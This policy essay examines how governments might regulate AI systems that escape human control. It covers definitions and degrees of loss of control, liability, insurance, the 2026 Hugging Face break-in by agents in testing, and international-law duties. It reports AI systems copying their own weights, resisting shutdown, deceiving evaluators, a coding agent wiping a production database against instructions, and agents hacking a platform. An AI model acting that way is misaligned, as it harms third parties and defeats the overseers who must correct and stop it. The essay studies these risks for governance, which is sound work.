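# Can governments regulate AI systems that nobody can control?

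## What does it mean to regulate an AI system that nobody controls?

The regulation of uncontrollable AI is the part of AI governance that deals with systems that neither their developers nor any public authority can reliably stop or redirect. The idea seems contradictory at first because laws rely on commands and penalties, which have no effect on software that follows nobody's instructions.

A quarantine order is a response to a virus, but it binds travellers, airlines and hospitals. Rules about AI work the same way. An AI system needs a company to build it, and chips, electricity and network connections to run. All of these belong to people, companies or states that a government can try to reach. A government can forbid a company to build a system, order the owner of a data centre to switch off machines, or seize the hardware, and governments can bind one another by treaty. Whether this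 works depends on who still controls something the system needs, and whether a government can reach them in time. The law professor Roberto Tallarita argued in 2023 that no company board can shut down a system that has already become uncontrollable, and a government that acts too late is in the same position.

### What a government can take hold of

Who holds each part of an AI system depends on how companies build and run it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a modern AI model as a network of simple calculating units, loosely inspired by the brain's neurons. Each connection between two units has a strength, expressed as a number called a weight. A finished model is essentially a very large file of these weights. Anyone with a copy of that file and enough chips can run the model, whether or not the developer agrees.

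Training produces the weights. The developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples, and software adjusts the weights whenever the model gets something wrong. For a leading model, the main stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing such a system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Inference is the use of the finished model. A person types a question, or sets an agent (a system that pursues a task over many steps with little supervision) to work, and the model computes an output. Running one copy takes a small fraction of the chips that trained it, although newer "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, use more than their predecessors. Compute is the usual word for this hardware and processing.

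The difference in scale between training a model and running it matters a great deal for law. Training a leading model is a large industrial project that few companies can afford and that would be hard to hide. Copying the model's file is a small, inexpensive task, and whoever receives the copy doesn't need to repeat the training.

Developers can also use a model without releasing it. Companies run models internally, for instance to write software or help with research on the next model, and they may do so before any customer sees the product or without ever selling it. A rule that takes effect only on release does not cover this internal use.

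### When control counts as lost

Bengio and colleagues use the term loss of control narrowly. It applies only when nobody controls at least one general-purpose AI system that is running, and when getting control back would be impossible or come at an extreme cost. (General-purpose systems can do many kinds of task.) A chatbot that threatens its user is behaving in a way nobody intended, but its operator can switch it off, so control is not lost. The definition covers active loss of control, in which the system's own behaviour undermines oversight. Bengio and colleagues treat passive loss of control separately, as the case in which people hand over so many decisions to AI that their own control weakens.

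Other official definitions are broader. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, defines loss of control as any situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, regardless of how difficult it would be to regain control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses similar language. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, point out that the European wording, taken literally, covers a model that cheats on a test. The wording matters because the European code requires developers to assess and mitigate loss of control, and a California statute lists it among the incidents they must report. Too wide a definition will leave regulators with more trivial cases than they can handle, while one that is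 too narrow may delay the duty until nobody can do much about the problem.

Losing control of an AI system, in the strict sense used by Bengio and colleagues, would require three things. The system would need certain capabilities, such as concealing its actions from overseers, carrying out long plans and blocking countermeasures. It would also need a tendency to use them to undermine human control, most plausibly because it is misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with what its developers or users intend. Finally, its environment would have to give it the opportunity, for example through internet access, permission to run code or move money, or a connection to a power grid or cloud platform.

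The environment is the easiest of these for a legislator to deal with, because people grant access and permissions and can withhold them. Stix and colleagues base their practical advice on it for this reason. Researchers have not agreed on which capabilities, or what level of them, would be enough to cause a loss of control, but a power grid operator can decide now what an AI system may access.

### Three degrees of lost control

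Stix and colleagues read 130 works to find out what people mean by the term in concrete cases, and found 40 scenarios that would fit at least one of four leading definitions. Only 12 described an outcome specifically enough to estimate its cost. They plotted these 12 by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt), using economic damage as a stand-in for both, and then distinguished three degrees.

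**Deviation** means that a system departs from what people intended and does some harm, but is easy to stop. In one recent case, an AI coding system wiped a production database after its user had told it to change nothing. Stix and colleagues limit the category to harm below about $1.4 billion, a figure they derived from a threshold that the US government set in 2011 for cyberattacks of national importance. None of the 12 scenarios fell below that limit, and they do not regard deviation as loss of control proper. Governments can treat such a system like any other defective product. The developer can still shut it down, so a court can award damages, a regulator can demand a report or a repair, and a shutdown order would take effect at once.

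**Bounded loss of control** covers great damage that people can eventually contain, though doing so may require great sacrifices. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall into this category. In one, an AI system locks human administrators out of critical infrastructure, severely slowing hospitals and ports. People eventually take the affected machines offline, but the AI system is hard to remove and recovery is slow. Orders to the developer may achieve little in such cases. A government would need emergency powers to make operators of networks, data centres and essential services disconnect, shut down or replace their machines. It would also need money and spare capacity, because hospitals may depend on the servers it switches off.

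**Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as harm can be. Stix and colleagues give the example of human extinction. The remaining four scenarios are all strict loss of control. A government can do nothing once it has happened, so a law can only help by preventing it. Events in a single country could cause it for everyone, which, as Stix and colleagues note, gives each state a selfish interest in what the others allow.

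The scheme is useful, but it uses a single dollar figure for both severity and persistence, so the graph has no place for a system that does modest harm and that nobody can get rid of. Such a system would have a low dollar figure at first, and a government might have no one to give an order to. The line between degrees can also be unclear. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a "creeping problem", since it may be hard to say when control was lost. An incident that begins as a deviation can also grow, so an official handling it may not know which degree it is.

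### Three periods for action

The choice of legal tools depends at least as much on where the weights are as on the amount of damage. The location of the weights divides the problem into three periods.

Before a dangerous system exists, a government has to deal with only the handful of companies that train the most capable models and the owners of the chips they use. It can set conditions on training or forbid it. But it must act on a forecast, because nobody can examine a model that does not exist yet.

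While the developer controls the system, whether it uses the system internally or offers it as a service to customers, every copy runs on machines that the developer owns or rents. The government can therefore, in principle, regulate every copy with a single order to one company. In this period, the government mostly lacks information, because officials rely on the developer to tell them what the system does.

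The last period begins when copies of the model run on computers outside the developer's control. The developer may have published the weights, a thief may have taken them, or the system may have copied itself to outside machines. Bengio and colleagues describe a laboratory study in which a model copied what researchers had presented as its own weights to new servers. They also reported in February 2026 that models could not yet reliably complete key steps of replication, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing. Once the weights have spread, a government has to find and regulate everyone with chips that can run the model, including people in countries where its orders have no force. This is critical only if the model is capable of serious harm, but by then a rule that applies only to the developer comes too late.

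The boundaries between these periods are not always clear. A developer can train one model while running another, and a system can do harm before it is finished. The agents that broke into the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face in 2026, for example, were still in OpenAI's training and evaluations, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*.

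### How likely experts think it is

Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Bengio and colleagues report that some find the extreme outcomes implausible, because they expect that AI systems will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Others think human extinction is a real possibility. They disagree because they have different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will use them.

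The available estimates of AI risk are based on different questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures. People who chose to attend the public event, held at Harvard, averaged 50.5% on a slightly altered question before it started.

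In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used a lower threshold for harm and a shorter period. In late 2025 they asked 272 experts how likely AI was to cause catastrophic harm by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. For AI with dangerous capabilities, the mean estimate was 21.5% if companies and governments carried on as before, and 12% if they took pragmatic, cost-effective measures. For misaligned AI, such measures lowered the estimate by eight percentage points, to 9%. The figures for dangerous capabilities include harm by malicious people, so they are not estimates of loss of control.

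Some individuals give much higher estimates. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites two. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without naming a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, reported that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that without more work on safeguards, large groups of AI agents could be capable of seizing control of the internet within six to twelve months.

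Averaging these figures would be a mistake. Wording alone can change such answers enormously. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a survey in which two descriptions of roughly the same milestone produced median dates more than 69 years apart. Several of the estimates also depend on what governments do, so a government cannot treat them as forecasts of something outside its influence. The drop from 21.5% to 12%, for example, is a guess about the effect of policy.

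### What "weakly plausible" means

Another approach is to assess the quality of the evidence instead of estimating probabilities. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026), Uuk, Koivula and colleagues graded 19 empirical studies of eight properties that theorists link to loss of control: acting independently, self-copying, pursuing a goal wrongly learned in training, persuasion, exploiting flaws in the scoring of a task ("reward hacking"), resisting shutdown, awareness of one's own situation, and strategic deception.

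Three of the reviewers scored each study independently and settled differences by majority vote. They asked whether the test measured the property, whether it covered all of it, and whether the result would hold outside the experiment. A study that failed on any of these counted as "speculative". A study that passed, but mostly with reservations, made the property "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on the result. Only a study with mostly good marks could make the property "highly plausible" or "highly implausible". "Weakly" therefore describes the strength of the evidence and does not mean that loss of control is improbable.

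Six of the eight properties were rated weakly plausible. Strategic deception had the broadest support. Of its seven assessments, five found at most a weak case for or against it, and two were speculative. The tests of resistance to shutdown show why the ratings stayed low. In one, models acted to keep themselves running, but the scenario gave them no way to preserve their goal except harmful action, so the researchers may have measured problem-solving rather than a drive to survive. Self-copying was rated speculative because the two available studies contradicted each other.

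Situational awareness was the exception, rated weakly implausible, and this is probably now the most outdated finding. The review covers systems only up to mid-2025, and Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that models regularly recognise when they are being tested. Situational awareness is also the only property whose verdict reversed direction when Uuk and colleagues tried stricter and more lenient scoring. Most of the other properties fell to speculative under strict scoring, while lenient scoring raised independent action and deception to highly plausible.

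Uuk and colleagues call loss of control as a whole "weakly plausible", which summarises their eight separate grades. They did not combine the grades into an overall verdict because nobody has a tested model of how the properties interact. They chose studies partly for how influential they were, which probably favours striking positive findings, but no property received more than a weak grade in favour.

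The studies' most common defect was that their results might not hold outside the laboratory, and none got a good mark on this measure. Uuk and colleagues suspect this may never change for the most dangerous properties, because nobody could responsibly run a fully realistic test. The Hugging Face break-in provides some evidence from outside the laboratory. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the safety report and co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and a permissive environment had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The panel nevertheless declined to predict a severe loss of control, and also declined to treat that uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will stay controllable.

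## Why might the task fall to the state and not to companies or courts?

While a developer still controls a model, nobody is better placed to stop the model than the developer's board. A government could leave that decision to the board and let courts punish carelessness afterwards. Tallarita (2023), in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, argued that boards will not be enough, based on what had just happened at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

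### The OpenAI board crisis

In 2023 a nonprofit with a mission to benefit all of humanity controlled OpenAI's commercial company, an unusual structure in which the investors had no formal say. In November the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for being "not consistently candid". Microsoft, which had invested $10 billion at the start of the year, prepared to hire Altman and key members of the team. About a week later Altman was chief executive again, and the board had new members.

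Tallarita drew five lessons from this, which Board Agenda, a magazine for company directors, sets out:

- A company that is serious about a social purpose has to limit the power of its executives as well as its investors. Traditional corporate governance does not do this.
- Even an inventive structure will struggle to contain the profit motive.
- Directors need more than independence. They also need reasons to pursue the social goal, such as outside scrutiny of their decisions.
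- The best hope for private governance is to make safety profitable.
- Boards need more "cognitive distance", meaning the difference between how AI developers and outsiders see the risks. A board with many AI experts may have too little of it, and so may a board of mainstream business people.

The second lesson rests on what the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call "amoral drift", the tendency of companies to shed their social commitments over time. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains the mechanism. Suppose a company with publicly traded shares gives up some profit to avoid harming people. A bidder offers a higher price for the shares, planning to recover the money by dropping the restraint. Each small shareholder knows that one decision to sell will hardly affect the outcome, so even those who prefer the restraint take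 the offer. Boards expect this and drop the restraint themselves. Many directors also believe they have a legal duty to maximise the value of the shares, though Hart and Zingales say this belief is mistaken.

Hart and Zingales propose moving power from shareholders to the board or to a controlling owner. OpenAI had done roughly that. According to the *Harvard Law Review* chapter, the pressure on it came from "superstakeholders", people and firms other than traditional shareholders who have a large stake in the company's future profits. OpenAI could not replace its staff, and it depended on Microsoft as both investor and supplier. The chapter predicts that Anthropic, which also gave its board unusual discretion, will probably drift toward profit for the same reason.

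Competition for capital makes this worse. Matteo Gatti, reviewing Tallarita's article for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, describes its argument that a company with a perfect contract against pursuing profit would attract less capital than rivals that leave the question vague. The safest company would therefore tend to be the smallest, and the dangerous work would happen at other companies.

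This is a lot to conclude from one episode. The board cited a lack of candour, not a dangerous model. The crisis shows that directors with full formal power could not enforce a decision that their staff and a major investor opposed. If engineers had reported that a model was escaping control, the staff and Microsoft might have supported the board.

Tallarita's "dire warning" does not depend on the profit motive. No contract can foresee every event, so company law gives somebody the right to decide what happens to the company's assets in unforeseen cases. Gatti describes this right as corporate governance's main safety valve. It works for a factory, which stops when its owner closes it, but a board's vote to shut down an uncontrollable AI system has no effect. Tallarita therefore recommends legal controls like those on nuclear proliferation and biological hazards, and thinks good corporate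 governance can help only "in the transitional phase".

A government that waited for that moment would do no better, so the case for the state has to rest on what it can do earlier. A government can set binding rules for a company and its competitors alike, and it does not need to sell AI systems to survive.

### A loss larger than the company

Even a perfectly run company, with a board that nobody could overrule, would have a financial reason to take too much risk, because it cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a company is worth $500 billion and its next model carries a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion in harm. Society's expected loss is $100 billion, but the company's is at most 1% of $500 billion, or $5 billion. If a $20 billion precaution would remove the risk entirely, society would come out $80 billion ahead. The company would be spending $20 billion to save at most $5 billion, so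 it would refuse if it considered only its own finances.

In general, the company's expected loss is *p* × min(*H*, *A*), where *p* is the probability of the harm, *H* is its size and *A* is what the company owns. Once *H* exceeds *A*, a larger harm does not increase the company's expected loss. If *p* is 1%, a measure that reduced the damage from $10 trillion to $1 trillion would save society $90 billion in expected losses, but the company would have no financial reason to pay for it, because either loss would bankrupt it. The company would need assets of $2 trillion before the $20 billion precaution paid for itself.

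The $5 billion may even be too high. Strine (2025), a former chief justice of Delaware, points out in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* that companies pay out profits all the time, and that shareholders often recover all their capital and more from companies that never fully compensate society for the harm they cause. Strine's examples include tobacco, asbestos and opioids.

The calculation leaves out that a catastrophe on this scale would hurt executives too. Some of them say they worry about such a catastrophe a great deal. Their conduct in 2026 is a partial test of how far that concern can replace a financial incentive.

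Lawyers call a party that cannot pay for the harm it causes "judgment-proof". *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, by the economist Shavell (1984), lists this inability to pay as one of four considerations that determine whether a society should control a risk through lawsuits or regulation. The others are whether private parties or officials know more about the risk, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

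Two problems count heavily against relying on lawsuits for catastrophic AI risk. The developer could not pay for the damage, and it might never face a claim, either because nobody could trace the damage to one model or because the disaster had left no working courts. Lawsuits do have an advantage, because a developer knows its own model better than any official does, and the threat of liability lets it use that knowledge without waiting for a regulator to write the correct rule. Shavell (1984) combined these effects in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* and found that each method alone leaves too much risk, because regulators know too little and injurers may escape suit or be unable to pay. Either method can be better than the other, but using both is generally best.

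Shavell wrote about accidents in general, four decades before anyone had to apply his analysis to frontier AI. The analysis supports adding regulation to liability where the potential harm exceeds the injurer's wealth, but it does not support barring victims from suing.

### Liability and punitive damages

Tort law, which lets injured people claim compensation, already applies to AI companies for at least some harms. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it America's current default mechanism for governing frontier AI. Under the usual standard, negligence, a victim must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care.

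The law professor Gabriel Weil would drop that requirement. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he argues that the development of frontier AI should fall under strict liability, the rule the law applies to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. People who do these things have to pay for any injury that results, however careful they were. Strine also favours strict liability, at least until companies have reliable ways to prove that their systems are safe.

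Strict liability would help many victims of ordinary accidents, but it would not narrow the gap in the example, because the $5 billion figure already assumes that the company loses every lawsuit. It can even give a judgment-proof company less reason to take precautions than a negligence rule would. Suppose a $3 billion measure would halve the risk, from 1% to 0.5%. Under strict liability, the measure would save the company only $2.5 billion in expected payments, so the company would decline it. Under a negligence rule, if courts treated the measure as reasonable care, a company that adopted it would owe nothing. It would save the full $5 billion, so it would pay the $3 billion. But this works only if a court can say what reasonable care is, and nobody yet knows which precautions would keep a highly capable system under control.

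Strine would also raise *A*, the sum at stake. If the company that caused the harm could not pay, liability would pass up the chain of ownership until it reached an owner with enough money, and individual investors would have to pay as a last resort. This would stop a rich company from hiding a dangerous project in a poor subsidiary, but few groups of owners have $10 trillion.

Nobody can collect damages after a true catastrophe, so Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that courts award them earlier, after near misses. If an AI system does limited harm in a way that reveals a risk of something far worse, the court would compensate the victim and add punitive damages for the catastrophe that could have happened.

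In the example, the company cannot pay for $9.5 trillion of the possible harm, which at a 1% risk is an expected loss of $95 billion. If there is a 20% chance of a related near miss, an award of $475 billion would make the company bear that expected loss in full. If the chance is only 10%, the award would have to be $950 billion, which the company does not have. A smaller award could still make the $20 billion precaution worth buying. Expected damages would have to rise by a little over $15 billion, and a 10% chance of a $160 billion award would be enough, as long as the precaution would also have prevented the near miss.

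The scheme therefore depends on near misses being much more likely than catastrophes, and on the same precautions preventing both. Weil accepts the first condition, writing that liability can deter large incidents only if more likely small ones accompany them. A system that behaved well until it was able to take control would cause no near misses for the courts to penalize. Weil also concedes, in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, that the second condition might fail because companies might learn to eliminate near misses without doing much about the underlying danger. Weil proposes making the award depend heavily on how closely the two risks are correlated, but a jury would have to estimate that correlation, and it is unclear how.

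*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) further objects that using punitive damages in this way would be unprecedented and might violate the Due Process Clause of the US Constitution. The paper adds that developers would get a very noisy signal, since they would have to guess which accidents a future court would punish and how severely.

Weil nevertheless thinks that liability should have the leading role. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) is a reply to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see tort law mainly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil argues that liability directly addresses the core problem, which is that developers impose risks on others without paying for them. This is a good reason to strengthen liability for the accidents that courts can handle, but in the worst cases, Weil's own conditions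 are the ones most likely to fail.

### Insurance, and the state as insurer

Compulsory insurance is another way to make a company pay before the harm occurs. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains how it can correct the behaviour of a judgment-proof company. An insurer would have to pay for an accident, so it charges riskier companies more and those that take precautions less. The premiums spread the expected loss over the years before any accident. The law has to make the insurance compulsory because a judgment-proof company gains nothing by insuring against claims it could never pay. Studies of environmental damage have found strong evidence that companies behave this way and that insurance mandates can improve matters.

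Requiring insurance works only up to the amount that insurers can pay. A $1 billion policy would greatly change the incentives of a small developer with $10 million in the bank, but the company in the example already had $500 billion of its own money at stake, so a $50 billion policy would change little. No private insurer could promise $10 trillion. A Harvard announcement (2026) of a talk by Weil describes insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities, but the framework still relies on punitive damages for uninsurable risks.

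The United States faced a version of this problem with nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, reactor operators carry private insurance, and all of them contribute to a shared fund if the damage from an accident exceeds that coverage. The law caps their total liability. Victims bear any loss above the cap unless Congress decides to pay, so the public carries the risk of the worst accidents.

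*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes similar rules for "Critical AI Occurrences", which a law might define by the amount of damage or the type of technical failure. The developer's liability would be strict, capped and exclusive, meaning that victims could claim only against the developer. Exclusivity and the cap reduce litigation and let insurers commit more money to the industry. In response to the concern that a cap invites recklessness, the paper notes that bankruptcy already limits what anyone can pay. For the same reason, a cap cannot close the gap. A cap of $500 billion would not change the incentives of the company in the example, and a lower one would weaken them further.

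*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes that the government act as the insurer of last resort and charge developers according to the risk they create. This could work in theory, because if removing the 1% risk cut the company's fee by $95 billion, the company would buy the $20 billion precaution. But to set that fee, officials would have to know that the risk was 1% and that the precaution worked. They would need to inspect the model and the company's safeguards, and they would need powers to make the company cooperate and pay, which would make the state a regulator.

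The state would not have enough money for every case either. According to a footnote in the proposal, governments are themselves judgment-proof in the face of existential risks. A promise of compensation has no value if humans go extinct, so against that risk the scheme can help only by putting pressure on developers in advance.

### The courts after the 2026 break-ins

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco after AI agents being tested at the company broke into Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two state laws much older than the technology, one against unfair business practices and one against public nuisances. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and that the attack was foreseeable, because the company tested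 models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press report *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the incident.

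An injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, binds even a company too poor to pay damages, and a court can issue one before a catastrophe happens. If Bonta wins, the case will show that existing law can reach a developer's internal testing. But no court has ruled yet, and the suit came four months after the attack. The plaintiff is also the state of California, using a public power, so a win would not show that private lawsuits are enough.

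The complaint contains some of the best evidence so far for Tallarita's doubts about boards. According to the Attorney General, OpenAI said it learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face, and a board cannot stop an attack it does not know about. OpenAI also told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though "lost control" is used more loosely here than in the strict definition from Bengio and colleagues. The state had trouble finding out more. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with public material and a few dozen redacted messages. That is one side's account, but it shows how much a court case can depend on records the defendant holds.

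Criminal law has a different difficulty, which is proving what the defendant knew. The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack anyone. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the Department of Justice, would not consider a charge under the present statute. The attorney Elimu Kajunju disagreed, arguing that after several such incidents, companies can no longer say they did not know what their agents might do. If that argument succeeds, each attack will make later ones easier to prosecute, but that will be of little help if the next attack is much worse. *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) suggests that Congress may need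 to act, and *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) describes essential gaps in liability, above all for the companies that develop the models.

Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, the company that suffered the attack, thinks existing cyber laws are likely to be enough to govern AI, according to Bolt (2026) in *Even After an AI Cyberattack*. Delangue spoke on 16 September at a summit held by the news outlet Politico. White, in *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers*, quotes the argument made there that it is "too easy" to blame the agent and conclude that no one is responsible. David Sacks, who chairs the US president's council of science advisers, told the same audience that regulations already hold AI companies responsible for harmful tools.

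Delangue does accept some role for government. In August, according to The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks*, Delangue called for mandatory public reporting of attacks by AI agents, which is a form of public governance, but stopped short of supporting a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security slow or terminate a model during a loss of control. Delangue's view deserves attention because Hugging Face was the victim, although the company also hosts other people's AI models and new controls could burden its business. The view concerns break-ins that leave a victim able to complain and a culprit able to pay. Existing law may be enough for such cases if the courts solve the problem of intent, but the view gives little guidance about harm that nobody could repair.

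The European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability, and the 2026 incidents have revived calls for one. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, said in an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) that people and businesses in Europe are not fully protected when large companies run experiments that cause harm. Much of the debate concerns harm during testing, before a company has sold anything.

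### Voluntary restraint

If fear of damages is too weak, companies may still hold back because their leaders are worried or because they want the public's trust. Several did so in the autumn of 2026.

Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. This counts against the simplest version of amoral drift, because a company held back a product it had strong commercial reasons to release. But OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the test and judged the result. It released the next model in the series, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Shelving a release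 also doesn't show whether a company uses the model internally, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were not running on a released product.

Anthropic went further by delaying a model it had not yet trained. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model, the long main stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. No incident had forced the decision. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

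By this estimate, about 5 to 7% of the six-week delay becomes extra time for the world. The estimate comes from a forecasters' model that must involve a good deal of guesswork, but a small effect is plausible because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue during the delay and its competitors have not stopped. The delay may be worth more than estimated if Anthropic uses it to make its own model safer, which was the stated purpose.

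The estimate is weaker evidence for state action than it appears. A government that ordered Anthropic alone to wait six weeks would gain about the same two or three days. The advantage of a law is that it can make all the leading developers wait together, so that none of them falls behind the others by being careful.

AI companies could try to agree among themselves to slow down. In September Amodei urged developers to do so, and White reports that several companies, including OpenAI and xAI, backed the proposal. On 18 September a group of chatbot subscribers sued, claiming that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors (*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, Associated Press, September 2026). Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce, because such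 agreements usually hurt customers, and it has no obvious exception for products that might be dangerous to everyone.

The suit is only an allegation, and speaking in favour of a slowdown is not the same as signing a contract. The companies disagree about how serious an obstacle antitrust law is. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Either an exemption or guidance would come from the state. The state could also require a slowdown by law, since companies that obey a statute have not made an agreement with one another.

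A country that passed a national law would face the same problem as a company that pauses alone, because its rivals might not follow. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the US House committee that would handle such a bill, told the Politico summit that it would be "extremely naive and extremely dangerous" to limit American companies and expect China to follow. Congress can restrict both Anthropic and OpenAI, but it has no authority over a developer in China, so a US law that stopped only American companies might gain little more time than Anthropic did.

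## Does the law already oblige states to prevent catastrophic AI harm?

China and the United States may already owe other countries a legal duty to restrain their AI developers. States have long had a duty under international law to stop dangerous activities on their territory from doing serious harm abroad. No international court has yet applied this duty to AI.

"State responsibility" can mean a government's political duty to protect people or its obligations under the law. The law professor Noam Kolt uses "responsibility" in the political sense in *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), arguing that policymakers have a responsibility to prepare for rare, extreme harm from AI as well as for everyday problems such as bias. Kolt wants regulators to try several unrelated strategies at once and to give worst-case outcomes more weight when they compare costs and benefits. Voters might be justified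 in removing a legislature that ignored this advice, but nobody could sue it on those grounds.

In international law, state responsibility means liability for a wrongful act. The rules are usually taken from a set of articles completed in 2001 by the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts and codifies international law. A state is liable if an act or failure to act that counts as its own breaches an international obligation. The obligations themselves come from treaties and from custom, meaning practices that states follow because they accept them as law. A state is therefore liable for catastrophic AI harm only if a treaty or custom required it to prevent that harm.

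### From smelter fumes to the climate

The duty to prevent harm abroad grew out of a dispute over pollution by a private company. In the 1930s a Canadian company's smelter at Trail, British Columbia, gave off sulphur dioxide that damaged crops and forests across the border in Washington State. Canada and the United States agreed in 1935 to let three arbitrators decide the dispute, as the United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941) records. In 1938 the arbitrators awarded $78,000 for damage since 1932, according to InforMEA, an online portal on environmental law. In their final award, in 1941, they declared that no state may "use or permit the use of its territory" to cause injury by fumes in another country, if the consequences are serious and the evidence is clear and convincing. They held Canada responsible for the smelter's conduct even though its officials had not caused the pollution.

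The Trail award concerned a single factory, and Canada had agreed to the arbitration. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, stated a broader duty in the 1949 Corfu Channel case, which arose after mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships. The court said that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states.

In 2001 the Commission also completed articles on transboundary harm, which turn the principle into a procedure for hazardous activities. They require a state to assess the risk, make operators get its permission, monitor them, and consult countries that might be harmed, though those countries cannot veto the activity. The articles expressly cover a low probability of disastrous harm, which is how many experts see loss of control. According to the International Law Commission's *Prevention of transboundary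 damage from hazardous activities*, states had concluded no treaty based on the articles by 2015. The articles therefore bind states only where they reflect customary international law.

The International Court of Justice gave a much fuller account of the duty in July 2025, in an advisory opinion on climate change. The opinion is not binding, but *The ICJ's Climate Change Advisory Opinion* (2025), by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, describes it as authoritative guidance on existing obligations. The Court applied the duty to a global risk to which many states and companies contribute, rejecting some governments' argument that it covers only direct harm from one country to another, like the smelter's fumes. A risk of significant harm is enough to trigger the duty, so a state cannot wait for the damage to occur.

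The state owes due diligence. It must use all means reasonably available to prevent the harm, but it does not break the law merely because the harm occurs. The Court's list of what this requires could almost serve as an outline for a national AI safety policy. A state must pass suitable laws and enforce them, regulate private operators, seek out scientific information, assess risks, and notify and consult other states where necessary. It must do more if the possible harm is more likely or more serious, and the Court expects more of states with greater means.

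For the climate, the Court called this standard "stringent" because science has established the risk beyond dispute. The risk of losing control of AI is not established to that degree. But the Court also agreed that a state fails in due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". The evidence review that rated loss of control "weakly plausible" was not applying a legal test, but evidence of that quality probably obliges a government at least to investigate. It is much less clear whether such evidence obliges a government to ban anything.

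### Does the duty cover software?

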